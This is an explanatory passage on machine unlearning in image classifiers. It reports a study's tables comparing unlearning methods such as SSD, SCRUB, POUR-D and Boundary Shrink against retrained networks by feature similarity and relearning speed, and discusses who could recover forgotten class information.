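*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared unlearned networks with ten retrained ones, which shows how much retraining itself varies. The study removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and compared the networks' features using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how far two networks agree on which images are alike, and a score of 1 means that their patterns of similarity match. The table includes a retrained network from outside the group of ten; SSD, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set; and POUR-D, a version of Le and colleagues' POUR.

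| Network | Accuracy, forgotten (%) | Accuracy, retained (%) | Similarity, forgotten | Similarity, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 98.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Original | 98.65 | 98.35 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 84.27 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 98.98 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 97.39 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 96.90 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Similarity between pairs of retrained networks ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84 on the forgotten images. Every unlearning method scored below this range, and Boundary Shrink made the forgotten images' features less similar to a retrained network's than they were before unlearning.

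Yong and colleagues also compared the directions in which the average features moved, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For forgotten images, Boundary Shrink scored 0.88 and the retrained network scored 0.96. For retained images, Boundary Shrink scored −0.28 and the retrained network scored 0.54. Boundary Shrink therefore moved the forgotten images roughly as retraining does, but moved the retained ones somewhat in the opposite direction.

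These differences don't prove that Boundary Shrink left information behind, because damage to a network also changes its features, and Boundary Shrink's accuracy on retained images fell by 14 points. Another method in the comparison, UNSIR, had a similarity of only 0.02 for forgotten images because it had damaged the network so badly that accuracy on retained images fell to 28%.

Relearning is a more direct test. Yong and colleagues trained networks on five forgotten images and counted the epochs the networks needed to recognise 90% of unseen images from the forgotten class. They did not include Boundary Shrink in this test.

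| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

After SSD and POUR-D, the networks relearned the class faster than retrained networks did and lost less accuracy on the other classes, which is good evidence that some information about the class remained. Fast relearning after SCRUB is weak evidence of this, because the network lost all its accuracy on the other classes. After Amnesiac, the network's features had a similarity of only 0.09 to a retrained network's, but none of the runs relearned the class. A large difference in features therefore doesn't always make forgotten information easy to recover.

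### Who could use the hidden traces

If the aim is only that a network's outputs reveal nothing about the forget set, traces in its features may not matter. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders only send images and receive labels. Those outsiders can't inspect the features or train a new last layer, because both require the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do both. Jeon and colleagues are concerned about this case because many people download and fine-tune open models.

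This reply doesn't apply to Apollo or the class membership attack, because both use a network's predictions. A method meant only to protect outputs still has to correctly label inputs near each forgotten image and assign images from forgotten classes to the right neighbouring classes.

Relearning scores may overstate what an attacker gains, even one who has the weights. *Source-Free Class Relearning* stresses that recovering a class doesn't reconstruct its training images. Anyone with enough photographs of a person could also teach a retrained network to recognise that person, so the added risk is only how much easier recovery is after unlearning than after retraining.

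The developer also holds the weights and may bring back forgotten information by accident. *Source-Free Class Relearning* cites earlier research on image classifiers in which further training on retained data alone reversed the unlearning of individual examples. The developer would therefore need to test the network again after each update, even if nobody outside the company sees the weights.
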